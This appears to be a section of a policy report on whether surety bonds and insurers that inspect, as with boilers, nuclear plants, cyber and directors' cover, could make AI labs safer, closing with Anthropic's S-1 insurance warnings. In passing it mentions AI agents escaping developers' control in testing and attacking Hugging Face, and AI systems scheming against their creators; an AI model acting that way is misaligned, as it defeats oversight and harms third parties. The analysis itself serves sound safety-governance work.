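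Bonds for cleaning up mines and oil fields have often failed to protect the public. The US Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977 requires coal companies to guarantee that they will restore the land they mine. It also lets regulators accept a financially strong company's own promise in place of a surety's, an arrangement called self-bonding. Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, three of the largest US coal companies, all had self-bonds when they filed for bankruptcy in 2015 and 2016.

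A self-bond gives no outsider a reason to check on the company, and it loses its value just when the state needs it. A leading AI lab might ask to self-bond, citing its valuation of many billions of dollars. Much of that value could disappear after a serious accident.

Even a bond from a real surety is of limited use if the amount is too low. Ho's *Managing Environmental Liability* found that in 11 of the 13 US states examined, oil and gas bonds were too small to cover the average cost of plugging an abandoned well. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* describes companies that see little reason to plug wells to recover such small bonds and instead declare bankruptcy, leaving the job to the government. The practice is so familiar that researchers and activists call it "the playbook".

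Texas has this problem despite the success of its 2001 law. Its bond amounts date from the early 1990s and fall well short of the $20,000 to $40,000 cost of plugging a well, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow*. Large companies drill wells and sell them to smaller ones, until the last owner cannot afford to plug them. A small bond can evidently drive out the weakest firms and still leave the public to pay much of the plugging cost when others fail.

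Choosing the right bond amount is difficult even for oil wells. *Direct Testimony of Robert Arscott, Ph.D* (2025) reports that plugging one abandoned well in New Mexico has cost between $31,000 and $778,000, and that the state's average rose from $30,000 in the 2019 financial year to $163,000 in 2024. Arscott opposed a plan to require $150,000 for every inactive or barely productive well. A Texas bill would have state engineers inspect wells and estimate the cost of plugging each one. PBPA's *Texas bill sets 15-year limit for inactive oil and gas wells* reports that the regulator would need 54 new employees in the first year and 86 by the third.

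Arscott testified on behalf of oil producers, who would have to pay for larger bonds, but raises a real difficulty. A bond costs more than the losses it covers, because the surety has to examine the firm, and the firm cannot use any cash it must deposit. Some firms that do more good than harm might close as a result. Arscott concludes that the best bond may be smaller than the expected clean-up cost.

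Arscott also argues that large companies have stronger reasons to plug their wells than any bond gives them, since they could lose their permits and damage their reputation if they don't. Operators have done about 95% of the plugging in New Mexico. The state has done the rest, and has rarely tried to collect on the bonds it holds.

### Would a surety make a rich AI lab safer?

A short formula shows how fast a surety's interest in safety shrinks as a lab gets richer. Let A be the lab's assets, B the amount of the bond, and d the fall in the yearly probability of an accident that costs at least B. If the surety can claim everything the lab owns, its yearly gain from preventing accidents is

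d × max(0, B − A).

The table applies this to the imagined lab's $300 million accident, a bond for the full amount, and the $2 million precaution (d = 1%).

| Lab's assets | Surety's loss in the accident | Surety's yearly gain from the precaution | Lab's yearly gain from the precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $250 million | $2.5 million | $500,000 |
| $100 million | $200 million | $2 million | $1 million |
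| $200 million | $100 million | $1 million | $2 million |
| $300 million or more | Nothing | Nothing | $3 million |

The two gains always add up to $3 million, so the surety has the most reason to inspect when the lab has the least reason to be careful. Surety bonds are therefore a sensible way to deal with small, poorly funded AI companies. A lab with billions of dollars would already have a financial reason to adopt this precaution, so its surety would have no financial reason to check that it had done so.

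The surety of a rich lab would still lose money in an accident large enough to bankrupt the lab. Suppose a lab with $10 billion in assets causes $30 billion of damage, and the surety and the victims share those assets in proportion to what each is owed. The surety pays out $300 million, recovers a third of it and loses $200 million. If the yearly chance of such an accident is 0.1%, removing the danger would save the surety only $200,000 a year on average, so it would not pay for a $500,000 inspection, although the total expected harm is $30 million a year.

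The evidence from Texas fits this pattern, since large drillers' violations hardly changed. This did little harm there, because small drillers caused a disproportionate amount of the damage and larger firms had better records. The labs that train the most capable AI models, however, are among the richest. A bond requirement that drove out small developers would move more of the work to the large labs, and nobody has shown that they are safer.

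Regulators would find it even harder to set the amount of a bond for an AI lab than for an oil well. They know roughly what it costs to plug a well because they have plugged many of them, but an AI accident could do no damage or cost more than any surety could pay. A bond that is too small would not influence how a leading lab behaves, while a very large one might be impossible to buy or might keep out smaller developers that pose little danger.

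Sureties might also dislike the terms. NASBP reports that sureties are reluctant to guarantee building work for more than two years after completion, because they cannot predict whether the contractor will still be in business. Harm from an AI model might appear later than that, particularly if the lab has let others download the model. Sureties also avoid bonds that pay a fixed sum whatever the actual damage, though such bonds would be the simplest way to remove the need to estimate the harm.

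A bond might work better for a narrower duty, such as running an agreed safety test before releasing a model. The government could base the amount on what a lab would gain by skipping the test. If the test took four weeks and each week of delay cost the lab $13 million in sales, the lab would gain $52 million by skipping it. The bond would have to exceed $52 million, or $104 million if the lab had only a 50% chance of being caught. But a fine of the same size would have the same effect on a lab that could easily repay the surety.

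## Case histories of insurers that inspect: boilers and nuclear plants

Michigan's insurers could judge a fuel tank mostly by its age and material. Judging a steam boiler or a nuclear reactor usually takes a visit, so the insurers that cover them employ engineers. In this work, which insurers call risk engineering, the insurer inspects a customer's operations, then advises the customer on preventing losses or requires changes as a condition of cover.

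Ben-Shahar and Logue argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can act as regulators, and sometimes do so better than governments. A condensed version for the Cato Institute gives their reasons. Government agencies often inspect only a small sample of the conduct they regulate, and their staff earn no more for preventing accidents. Courts see only the evidence that the parties bring. An insurer has records of many customers' accidents and a financial reason to use them. It can also attract customers by requiring a cheap precaution and cutting the premium by more than the precaution costs.

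A risk-based premium works much like a tax on risk. Firms that can reduce their risk cheaply do so, and the others pay more. Insurers may also understand a risk better than the customer does. A factory owner knows whether the building has sprinklers, but probably not how much they reduce the chance of a serious fire. Ben-Shahar and Logue describe product liability insurers that review designs and warning labels, and pollution insurers that send engineers to look at landfills. They also cite evidence that workplaces, especially at larger firms, became safer where insurers adjusted each employer's premium to its accident record.

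Some of these methods would not work well on an AI lab. To save money, insurers often accept an applicant's answers and investigate them only after a claim, when they can refuse to pay if an answer was false. This encourages honesty, but a lab could answer every question honestly without knowing what its newest model can do. An insurer that wanted to find out would have to examine the model, as boiler inspectors examine boilers.

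### Steam boilers and factories

In the 1850s a steam boiler exploded in the United States almost every four days, according to the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, now called HSB. Many factory owners assumed their boilers would eventually explode and kill a worker or two. The company's founders belonged to a club that debated whether selling insurance together with inspections would help.

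Boiler inspection began before boiler insurance, so owners were willing to organise inspections even when the inspectors had no money at stake. Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* (c. 1916) traces the business to a public meeting in England after a disastrous explosion in 1854. The meeting led to an association in Manchester that offered inspections but at first paid nothing if a boiler exploded. A company that combined inspection with insurance opened in 1859, and Hartford followed in 1866.

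Inspectors looked for faults such as corrosion, cracked plates and leaking tubes. In 1915, according to Fitch's figures, they found 178,992 defects and classed 22,077, or 12%, as dangerous. The dangerous defects included 6,683 defective tubes, 453 overloaded safety valves and 40 boilers with no pressure gauge.

Fitch puts inspection costs at about half of premium income and warns that cutting them would risk a large rise in claims. By the 1950s the share was lower, but inspection still cost more than claims. According to Brannigan's *Current Ratemaking Procedures in Boiler and Machinery Insurance*, inspection took 32.4% of the main part of the premium from 1956 to 1958, after an adjustment for rising costs, and claims took 26.9%.

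In Hartford's early years, a factory with two boilers could buy $4,000 of cover for $40 a year. If half of that went on inspection, lowering the yearly chance of a total loss by half a percentage point would save enough in expected claims to cover the $20. The insurer did not need to recover the whole cost this way, because owners valued the inspection itself. As Fitch notes, a manufacturer gains more from preventing an explosion than from collecting insurance after one.

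The number of explosions that inspectors prevented is harder to estimate. Fitch reports that inspection reduced losses relative to premiums. Premiums also fell, from 1–1.5% of the amount of cover to an average below 1%. Together, these changes imply that losses per dollar of cover fell. But policies had also grown much larger, which alone would lower losses per dollar because few explosions destroy everything a policy covers. Owners who bought inspections may also have been more careful than those who did not.

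Locomotive boilers provide some evidence that public rules improve safety. Most were uninsured, and their accident record was very bad. A few years before Fitch wrote, the Interstate Commerce Commission, a federal agency, began to require its approval for their design, construction and inspection. The number of explosions then fell noticeably, although Fitch had only a year or two of figures. If the rules caused the fall, boilers could become safer without an insurer having money at stake.

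The work of insurers and governments on factory boilers is almost impossible to separate. By Brannigan's time, most states required certain boilers to have a certificate from a licensed inspector, and insurers' inspectors generally held such licences. An owner who ignored an inspector's warning therefore risked losing the certificate as well as the insurance, a penalty that applied even to owners who did not care about insurance. Better boiler designs and the spread of electric power would have reduced explosions in any case.

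Fire insurance for factories developed similarly. From 1835, mill owners in New England set up mutual insurers that inspected members' mills and rewarded good fire protection with cheaper cover. According to Ben-Shahar and Logue, the insurance industry developed many of the fire standards that builders, courts and lawmakers later accepted. Insurers may therefore deserve some credit for the public codes too.

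### Nuclear insurers and the institute

At least four organisations inspect American nuclear power plants. One is the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, covers nuclear plants' liability to the public. This includes evacuees' living expenses, according to the NRC. According to the pool's *Engineering for Safety*, its engineers gather information at the plants for setting premiums and recommend ways to make accidents less likely or less harmful. They also keep in touch with the other inspecting bodies to avoid repeating their work. Trout points out that the pool has no competitors for this cover, so no rival can free-ride on its advice.

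Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is a mutual insurer owned by nuclear utilities. It pays for damage to their plants and for decontamination after an accident. According to the rating agency AM Best, NEIL provides essentially all the property insurance for US nuclear utilities (quoted in Captive International, *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed*, 2024).

The utilities set up the fourth body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), to inspect one another's plants and share good practice. It does not sell insurance.

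| Organisation | What it loses in an accident | What it can do after an inspection |
|---|---|---|
| American Nuclear Insurers | Claims from the public, up to the policy limit | Recommend changes and use the findings in pricing |
| NEIL | The cost of repairs and decontamination, up to the policy limit | Raise the premium or deductible, or suspend cover |
| INPO | No insured losses | Press managers for changes, or warn the board and the regulator |
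| NRC | No insured losses | Order a shutdown or suspend the licence |

NEIL's contracts show how an insurer can use its access to gain influence. *Nuclear Insurance Protection* (Clark, 2014), a submission to the NRC, includes the 2013 policies for the South Texas Project, a two-reactor plant. The policies provided $2.75 billion of cover, and the first $500 million cost about $3.25 million a year.

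Under that first policy, NEIL could inspect the plant at any reasonable time, though it had no duty to. If its representative found a dangerous condition, NEIL's representative could ask the plant to fix the equipment or take it out of service. If the plant did not comply, NEIL could immediately suspend cover for that equipment and for any damage the repair would have prevented. The plant could still claim if it showed that the damage had nothing to do with its refusal.

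NEIL also had its own written standards, including minimum requirements for every plant. A plant that broke one could face a higher premium, a higher deductible (the part of each loss that it pays itself) or a suspension of cover. The increases normally took effect on the 31st day after NEIL's letter, which gave the plant time to ask for an exception. In a dispute, the plant could ask a panel of employees from other member utilities for a non-binding opinion.

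These terms gave NEIL far more access and influence than Avalon Re's investors had with the oil companies. NEIL dealt directly with the plant and could act between renewals. A utility also could not easily drop its coverage, because federal rules require nuclear plants to have property insurance.

Trout states that NEIL's members must join INPO, but the link between the two organizations is looser than this rule suggests. Under the 2013 policy, cover ended automatically if INPO suspended or cancelled a plant's membership and NEIL was not told within five business days. If the plant reported a suspension in time, it kept its cover, although NEIL's board could still cancel the policy with 60 days' notice. The policy based penalties on NEIL's own standards, not INPO's ratings, though NEIL may have considered those ratings when it set the basic premium.

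### Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By then, private insurers had been covering nuclear operators' liability for more than twenty years. American Nuclear Insurers' largest policy had grown from $60 million to $140 million by about the time of the accident, according to its own timeline.

Mutual insurers were also in this market. Two months after the accident, Proom (1979) wrote to the NRC on behalf of American Nuclear Insurers and a group of mutuals. But these mutuals belonged to all their policyholders, not to the nuclear utilities in particular, so their members had no special knowledge of reactors.

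The accident shows that liability insurance is not enough to prevent a serious failure. The insurers may still have prevented other accidents, since nobody knows how many there would have been without them. They also had little at stake in this kind of loss, because little radiation escaped and most of the damage was to the reactor itself, which a liability policy does not cover.

The utilities created INPO later that year. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* calls this an unusual step, because the utilities oversaw INPO while giving it the authority to press each of them for changes. It says they supported INPO because they recognized that any one utility's actions affect all the others.

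INPO has used that authority against senior managers. In one case Trout describes, a utility ignored INPO's warnings, so INPO shared them with the utility's board and the NRC. The utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

Devanney, a critic of the NRC, credits INPO rather than the NRC with making plants safer after 1979. In Devanney's account, INPO's inspectors were experienced plant operators who knew where to look for problems, and the law gave every utility a stake in the others' safety. The Price-Anderson Act requires every reactor owner to contribute if the damages from one accident exceed the responsible plant's insurance, an arrangement Devanney calls a "suicide pact".

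However, Congress introduced these shared payments in 1975, and the utilities set up INPO only in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The prospect of a large bill was apparently not enough to make them act. Fear of another accident, and of how the public and the NRC would respond, probably mattered more.

### Whether mutuals inspect better

Trout would like the leading AI labs to form a mutual and regards the nuclear industry as a successful precedent. Members of NEIL, the nuclear industry's mutual, share the cost of one another's accidents. In 2013, NEIL could charge the South Texas Project up to $32.5 million, ten times the project's yearly premium, if members' losses required it. In the 2001 policy that Wilson (2002) sent in *Nuclear Insurance Protection*, the limit was $6.6 million, five times a smaller premium. According to Captive International, NEIL had never made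 such a charge as of May 2024.

If members had to inspect one another's plants themselves, they might still free-ride on each other's inspections, as bondholders can. NEIL avoids this by employing engineers on behalf of all its member utilities, much as the bank in Diamond's model monitors borrowers for its depositors. Unlike those depositors, the utilities understand the work and can judge whether the engineers do it well.

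A utility may lose more from a shutdown than from NEIL's charge. Suppose a plant sells $2.5 million of electricity a day, and an accident elsewhere leads the NRC to close every similar plant for two weeks. The plant would lose $35 million in sales, slightly more than the $32.5 million that NEIL could demand under the 2013 policy. It would lose more than $900 million if the closure lasted a year. Members of a mutual might put much less pressure on one another in an industry where one firm's accident could not shut down the others.

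The nuclear record also does not allow a fair comparison between mutuals and other insurers. American Nuclear Insurers, which is a pool of insurance companies rather than a mutual of utilities like NEIL, sends engineers to the plants too. The two insure different losses at the same plants under the same regulator, so nobody can tell whose inspections prevented more accidents. American Nuclear Insurers also runs another pool that reinsures part of NEIL's risk, so the two are not fully separate.

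The regulator's contribution is just as hard to isolate. NEIL could suspend cover if the NRC ordered a plant to shut down, so a utility that defied the regulator could lose its insurance. Utilities probably took INPO's warnings more seriously because INPO could pass them to the NRC. INPO and the NRC work together closely enough that INPO wrote part of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). A mutual insurer probably helped make nuclear plants safer, but it worked alongside a regulator that could close them.

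### Which conditions hold for AI labs

Boilers and reactors are physical objects that fail in known ways, and their insurers had access to them. Nuclear insurers also had few customers and very large sums at stake. Boiler insurers, by contrast, served many small factories, and for years the usual cover was only about $5,000 per boiler. They could still afford to inspect because each visit was cheap and boilers exploded fairly often.

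| Condition | Steam boilers | Nuclear plants | AI labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A physical plant to examine | Yes | Yes | Only in part |
| Known ways of failing | Yes | Mostly | Few |
| Few customers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Large policy limits | No | Yes | Possible |
| A right of entry | Yes | Yes | Only if a contract or law grants it |

An insurer that sold enough cover to a handful of labs could afford specialist engineers to inspect them. On a policy as large as the South Texas Project's $2.75 billion, a $500,000 inspection would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of a total loss by 0.02 percentage points. But a lab that didn't have to buy cover could refuse to let the engineers in.

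Inspectors of AI labs would find it much harder to know what to look for. A boiler inspector who found corrosion could draw on experience with thousands of other corroded boilers. In the ten years to 1915, inspectors recorded almost 1.7 million defects and judged about 11% of them dangerous. Nobody has a comparable record for AI models. The incidents in which OpenAI lost control of agents during testing could be the start of one. An insurer that studied such incidents at every leading lab might learn which kinds tend to come before serious damage. But a new model may fail in ways that no earlier model did, so the record would go out of date faster than one for boilers.

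An insurer could also do less about a danger it found at an AI lab than about one at a nuclear plant. An inspector can visit the lab's data centre, but the danger lies mainly in how the lab's models behave. If NEIL persuades a utility to take a pump out of service, the pump stays off until somebody turns it on again. A lab can withdraw a model from its own customers, but not the copies that other people have downloaded.

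A nuclear accident that harms the public will almost always wreck the plant as well, so an insurer that covers only the plant still has a strong reason to prevent accidents that would hurt other people. An AI model, by contrast, could disable a power grid without damaging any of the lab's computers. A property insurer like NEIL would lose nothing, so it would have no financial reason to look for the danger. Inspection powers like NEIL's would be useful for AI only if the insurer that held them covered harm to others.

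## Cyber and directors' insurance: insurers that priced without inspecting

Boiler and nuclear insurers sent engineers to inspect what they covered, while cyber insurers mostly sent questionnaires. An AI lab's dangers lie in its software, so it may resemble a cyber insurer's customers more than it resembles a power station.

### What people expected of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance grew out of a 2002 California law that made companies tell residents when their personal data was stolen. People who learned of a theft could sue, and insurers began to sell cover for the legal costs. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) cites a 2015 study in which breached companies' legal costs averaged $1.07 million, slightly more than they spent on detecting and investigating the breach. Later policies also covered ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and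 demand payment.

*The Evolution of Cyberinsurance*, an early paper, predicted that insurers would offer discounts for better security and so give companies a reason to follow best practice. By October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security had gathered experts to discuss how to help the market grow. Officials and companies thought insurers could encourage good security better than the government could. An insurer sees claims from many companies, so it could compare those with and without a particular defence. It could then cut premiums for companies that adopted whatever worked, and update its requirements each year at renewal.

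The cyber insurance market grew, and *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) puts it at $16.6 billion in the United States. But Schwarcz and Wolff argue that insurers never worked out which defences were best or used discounts to encourage companies to adopt them. Most insurers set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, so a company that spends heavily on security may pay as much as a careless competitor.

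### Why insurers learned so little

A questionnaire might ask whether a company encrypts its data or requires multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). A company can truthfully answer yes even if it encrypts badly or has forgotten to protect some old accounts. *The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance* (2020), a study of how insurers choose customers and handle claims, makes the same distinction between having a defence and having one that works. The insurer often deals with the manager in charge of security, who is reluctant to hand over evidence of poor performance. For some clients, the yearly check covered only whether the organisation had changed its business or made a claim.

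Some answers may also be false. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) models the insurer's threat to investigate after a claim and refuse to pay.

That threat works only if the client has enough to lose. Suppose the imagined lab tells its insurer that it has adopted the $2 million precaution. If it is telling the truth, it pays $2 million for the precaution and a $3 million premium, or $5 million a year. If it is lying, it pays only the premium but has a 2% chance of an accident. Even if the insurer catches every lie and refuses to pay, the lab can lose only its $100 million, an expected cost of $2 million. Lying therefore costs the same $5 million as honesty, and less if the insurer ever misses a lie. For a lab with at least $300 million, that expected cost would be $6 million if every lie were caught, so the insurer would have to catch only slightly more than a third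 of lies to make honesty cheaper. When the insurer refuses to pay for the poorer lab's accident, the victims are left $200 million short.

A technical test would catch more lies than a form, but it costs money and annoys customers. On a $5 million policy with a 2% yearly chance of a full claim, a fair premium is $100,000. A $20,000 test would add a fifth to that price and pay for itself only if it cut the chance of a claim to 1.6% or lower. The customer could also switch to a competitor that requires less. Schwarcz and Wolff report in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that brokers and clients press insurers to keep assessments light, and that many insurers stay with questionnaires to avoid upsetting clients. Trout adds that insurers in a new market may deliberately charge too little to win customers and collect claims data faster than their rivals.

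The claims data were also incomplete and soon out of date. Companies had to report thefts of personal data but few other incidents, so they kept most attacks quiet. Hackers also changed their methods as their targets improved their defences. A surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. A discount based on the previous five years' claims might have rewarded companies for defending against older kinds of attack.

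Insurers could still have learned from each attack if they had seen the investigators' findings. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) explains why they often didn't see them. It draws on more than sixty interviews with lawyers, insurers, regulators and forensic investigators, who work out how hackers got in. After an attack, a company commonly lets a lawyer run the investigation. US law generally keeps a client's communications with its lawyer confidential, and this can extend to specialists the lawyer hires. If the company shares a report with its insurer, it may lose that protection, and people suing it could then use the report as evidence.

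Lawyers therefore often refuse to give insurers anything in writing, and increasingly tell investigators not to write a final report. They also often tell investigators not to recommend improvements, so even the attacked company may learn little. One investigator recalled a case in which the lawyer in charge specialised in property and did not understand the relevant security standards.

Insurers helped create this practice. Lawsuits were among the largest costs of early data breaches, so insurers brought in lawyers quickly to limit those costs. The practice spread to ransomware, where legal costs are usually a smaller part of the loss. An insurer saves money on the current claim by keeping the evidence out of court, but loses information that could have prevented later claims.

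### Directors' and officers' insurance

Insurers of company directors had much better access to their customers but did not use that access to monitor them after the sale. Directors' and officers' insurance pays when shareholders sue a company or its managers, usually for misleading investors. Nearly all US public companies buy it, and most lawsuits settle for less than the policy limit. The insurer therefore usually pays for managers' misconduct, which gives it some reason to prevent it.

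For *Predicting Corporate Governance Risk* (2007), Baker and Griffith interviewed 41 people in the directors' insurance business between late 2004 and early 2006. The 21 underwriters, who decide which customers to accept and on what terms, came from 14 companies. The others were six brokers, four people who bought insurance for large companies, four who handled claims, three actuaries and three lawyers.

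The underwriters said they examined each company thoroughly before selling it a policy. They read public filings and met senior managers, usually under agreements that let them see confidential information. Since 1996, one insurer had kept a database of directors and officers whom shareholders had sued. Underwriters cared more about a company's culture and its managers' character than about the formal matters academics usually study, such as how its board is organised.

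That scrutiny stopped once the insurer had sold the policy. In *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* (2007), Baker and Griffith report that insurers did not monitor how a company was run during the policy term or control its legal costs after a claim. They blame this partly on the managers, who buy the cover for their own benefit and have little desire to be supervised.

The D&O Diary's *Why Aren't D&O Insurers Better Corporate Governance Monitors?* (2006) gives an insider's explanation. Its author, one of the people Baker and Griffith interviewed, had run an insurance business founded on the idea that customers would welcome help preventing lawsuits. Many did not want it even for free, because it took up their time. Some outside lawyers saw the service as competition, or as a trick to find grounds for refusing claims. Other insurers offered similar cover at the same price without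 the bother. Expert staff were expensive, and a well-run company could still be sued.

Insurers also had little money to gain from monitoring. Baker and Griffith put the yearly chance of a shareholder class action at about 2% and the average settlement in 2005 at just over $24 million. That gives an expected cost of about $480,000 a year, before legal fees. Monitoring that removed a quarter of the risk would save $120,000 a year, and several insurers would often share the saving. The largest companies bought an average of $158 million of cover, but most insurers would each sell no more than $10 million of it.

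*Changing Guards* (Verstein, 2022) suggests that insurers also tolerate bad management because they expect to recover their losses from the same customer in later years. Verstein would therefore force companies to change insurers regularly. This problem should be smaller for an AI catastrophe, because an insurer that doubled the imagined lab's $6 million premium after the accident would need 50 years to recover $300 million.

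### What interviews can show

The statistics from Texas and Michigan show that accidents fell, but not how much insurers contributed by inspecting, pricing or refusing customers. Interviews can show what insurers did and why, for example that an insurer never asked a question it had the right to ask. Baker and Griffith also had little choice but to use interviews, since prices and policy limits were not public and no database measures a company's culture.

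Their interviewees were not a random sample, because leaders of a trade association suggested the first ones and interviewees suggested others. Underwriters might also exaggerate their skill, so their accounts of careful pricing are less convincing than the finding that they did not monitor, which reflects poorly on them. *Failed Governance* (2018), an essay on a later book by Baker and Griffith, reports the book's finding that premiums did not really vary with risk.

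The timing of the interviews also matters, because they followed a series of corporate scandals, when insurers were unusually strict. One company's insurance buyer said an application that once took half an hour now took a week. Baker and Griffith warn that underwriters may become less selective when competition increases. Interviews also cannot establish whether insured companies commit more fraud than they would without insurance. The D&O Diary doubts that they do, because insurance does not remove managers' fear of prosecution and public disgrace.

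### Does insurance only repair its own damage?

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, two law professors whose 2022 article Trout discusses, raise a broader objection. They doubt what they call the "regulation thesis", the claim that insurers can make their customers safer than they would have been without insurance. They argue that most of an insurer's tools only limit the carelessness that insurance itself encourages.

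Suppose an uninsured lab has a 2% yearly chance of an accident. It buys insurance and takes less care, and the chance rises to 3%. The insurer's inspections then lower it to 2.2%. The insurer could truthfully say its inspections had reduced the risk, but the public would have been slightly safer if the lab had never bought the policy.

Abraham and Schwarcz apply the same reasoning to deductibles. A lab that must pay the first $20 million of any loss has a reason to be careful, but only because that part is uninsured. Trout accepts the point but calls it misleading, because a small deductible can change behaviour more than its size suggests. Abraham and Schwarcz also expect free-riding among insurers to discourage spending on prevention, although they accept that specialist insurers can be effective.

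Their argument usefully corrects claims that count every inspection as a gain, but it does not show that insurance can never reduce harm overall. As Trout's test implies, an insurer can improve a lab's behaviour more if the lab was already careless. The improvement in Texas only partly supports this, because a surety bond leaves a firm's own money at risk.

### Trout's reply

Responding to Schwarcz and Wolff in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) agrees that insurers may fail without help from public policy, but thinks the record of cyber insurance has improved. Insurers now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses, partly through agreements with cloud companies that already hold much of the information. They have also agreed on some defences that customers must have, including multi-factor authentication.

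This is evidence that insurers have better access, but Trout, whose employer sells AI insurance, gives no figures on whether customers make fewer claims once insurers start scanning them. Even a lower claims rate among scanned customers would not show that scanning prevents claims, because companies with good security may be more willing to accept a scan. A convincing study would have to compare similar scanned and unscanned companies, or follow the same companies before and after scanning began.

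The closest evidence Trout cites is a US study of drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. These drivers were safer to begin with, and then became 30% safer still. Monitoring can evidently change behaviour, although driving more gently is a much smaller sacrifice for a driver than delaying a new model would be for a lab.

A scan of a lab's network might find a poorly protected server but would not show what the lab's models can do. An insurer would need red-teaming for that, which means testing a model by trying to make it misbehave. Trout points out that this is far cheaper than stress-testing a nuclear plant. An insurer could red-team a public model without much help from the lab. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models, which an insurer could not have tested without OpenAI's cooperation.

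Trout also defends crude pricing. If premiums rise with the size of a lab's business, the lab at least pays more when it takes more risk by expanding. This might slow a reckless industry a little, but a lab that made each model safer would still get no reward.

Trout's best argument is that how cyber insurers handle routine breaches is a poor guide to how they would handle catastrophes, which they cannot study by waiting for claims. Most cyber policies have low limits or exclude catastrophes, but the few large insurers that sell bigger policies are investing in risk models and in services to prevent losses. Research on pollution insurance also supports Trout. Insurance for frequent, minor pollution seems to have had little benefit or to have made firms more careless, whereas insurance for serious events such as oil spills and leaking tanks seems to have reduced harm.

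Miazad (2024) interviewed insurance experts and found that directors' insurers are beginning to monitor how companies manage climate risk, which threatens the insurance industry's own survival. If AI threatened insurers in the same way, they might watch labs more closely than they have watched other companies.

Insurers might also refuse to cover the danger. Many cyber insurers already exclude attacks on critical infrastructure, which would include the imagined lab's attack on a power grid. Trout expects insurers to do the same with AI catastrophes unless labs form a mutual or the government intervenes. The argument therefore supports specially designed insurance more than the cover insurers would choose to sell.

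### Which failures would recur with AI labs

Reliance on questionnaires is the problem that insurers of AI labs could most easily avoid. Cyber insurers have thousands of customers, many with small policies, while an insurer with large policies for a few labs could afford to inspect each one. But if 30 insurers each covered $10 million of a lab's risk, as they might in directors' insurance, they would free-ride on one another's inspections, as bondholders do, unless they shared the cost or let one of them inspect for all.

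Competition among insurers would remain a problem as long as a lab could choose one that asked fewer questions. A lab would have more to hide than most cyber insurance customers, since its unreleased models are its most valuable secrets. But if few insurers were willing to offer large policies, they would have less need to please the lab.

Claims data would probably be even less useful than in cyber insurance, because serious accidents are rarer and new models can fail in new ways. Schwarcz and Wolff add that if criminals use AI to write malware, the victim and its insurer may never learn that AI was used. Trout expects fewer intelligent opponents who adapt to each new defence, except for AI systems that scheme against their creators, one of safety researchers' main worries. Insurers would have to rely on testing and on reports of near misses, and labs have little reason to volunteer those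 reports. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never built a system for verifying what customers claimed.

Schwarcz and Wolff therefore argue that governments should require incident reports, audits and tests now. They admit that regulators would also struggle to decide which safeguards to demand. Still, the reports would help insurers as well as regulators. In cybersecurity, the United States did not pass a law requiring reports of major cyberattacks on critical infrastructure until 2022.

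Legal secrecy is the failure most likely to recur. After a serious accident, a lab could face lawsuits from victims and governments, so its lawyers would want to control the investigation. An insurance contract could require the lab to share the findings, but if sharing them helped the victims win, the insurer would pay more too. Schwarcz and colleagues propose keeping investigations of cyberattacks confidential, whether or not a lawyer runs them, but requiring companies to disclose specific technical evidence. Trout prefers strict liability for certain catastrophes, so that a report showing carelessness would do a lab less damage in court.

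## What filings and contracts show about insuring AI labs today

Labs keep their insurance contracts private, but a US company must describe its main risks to investors before it first sells shares to the public. The best public evidence of a lab's insurance position is therefore Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on October 26.

### Anthropic's disclosures

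Anthropic warns that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for a catastrophic AI-related incident (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It adds that one insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm, according to *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026). Capacity is the money insurers are willing to risk, and new investors could supply more of it without learning anything about AI. A lack of expertise is worse for monitoring, because an insurer that cannot judge a lab's safety gains little from inspecting it.

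Companies have a legal reason to mention anything that might go wrong, since shareholders can sue over dangers they weren't told about. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That statement is therefore weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. Anthropic's warning about insurance is stronger evidence about its coverage, because the company knows the limits of its own policies.

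Anthropic has already had one very large loss, having agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose pirated books it had used in training. Its insurance did not cover all of it, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Semafor reports that Anthropic would pay part of the settlement from its own funds, while CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes the whole settlement as coming from the company's balance sheet. Neither gives the insurers' share.

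Anthropic can afford the settlement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's money on hand at $131 billion, and the settlement is about 1% of that. The $131 billion would also pay for the imagined lab's $300 million accident more than 400 times, though Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing.

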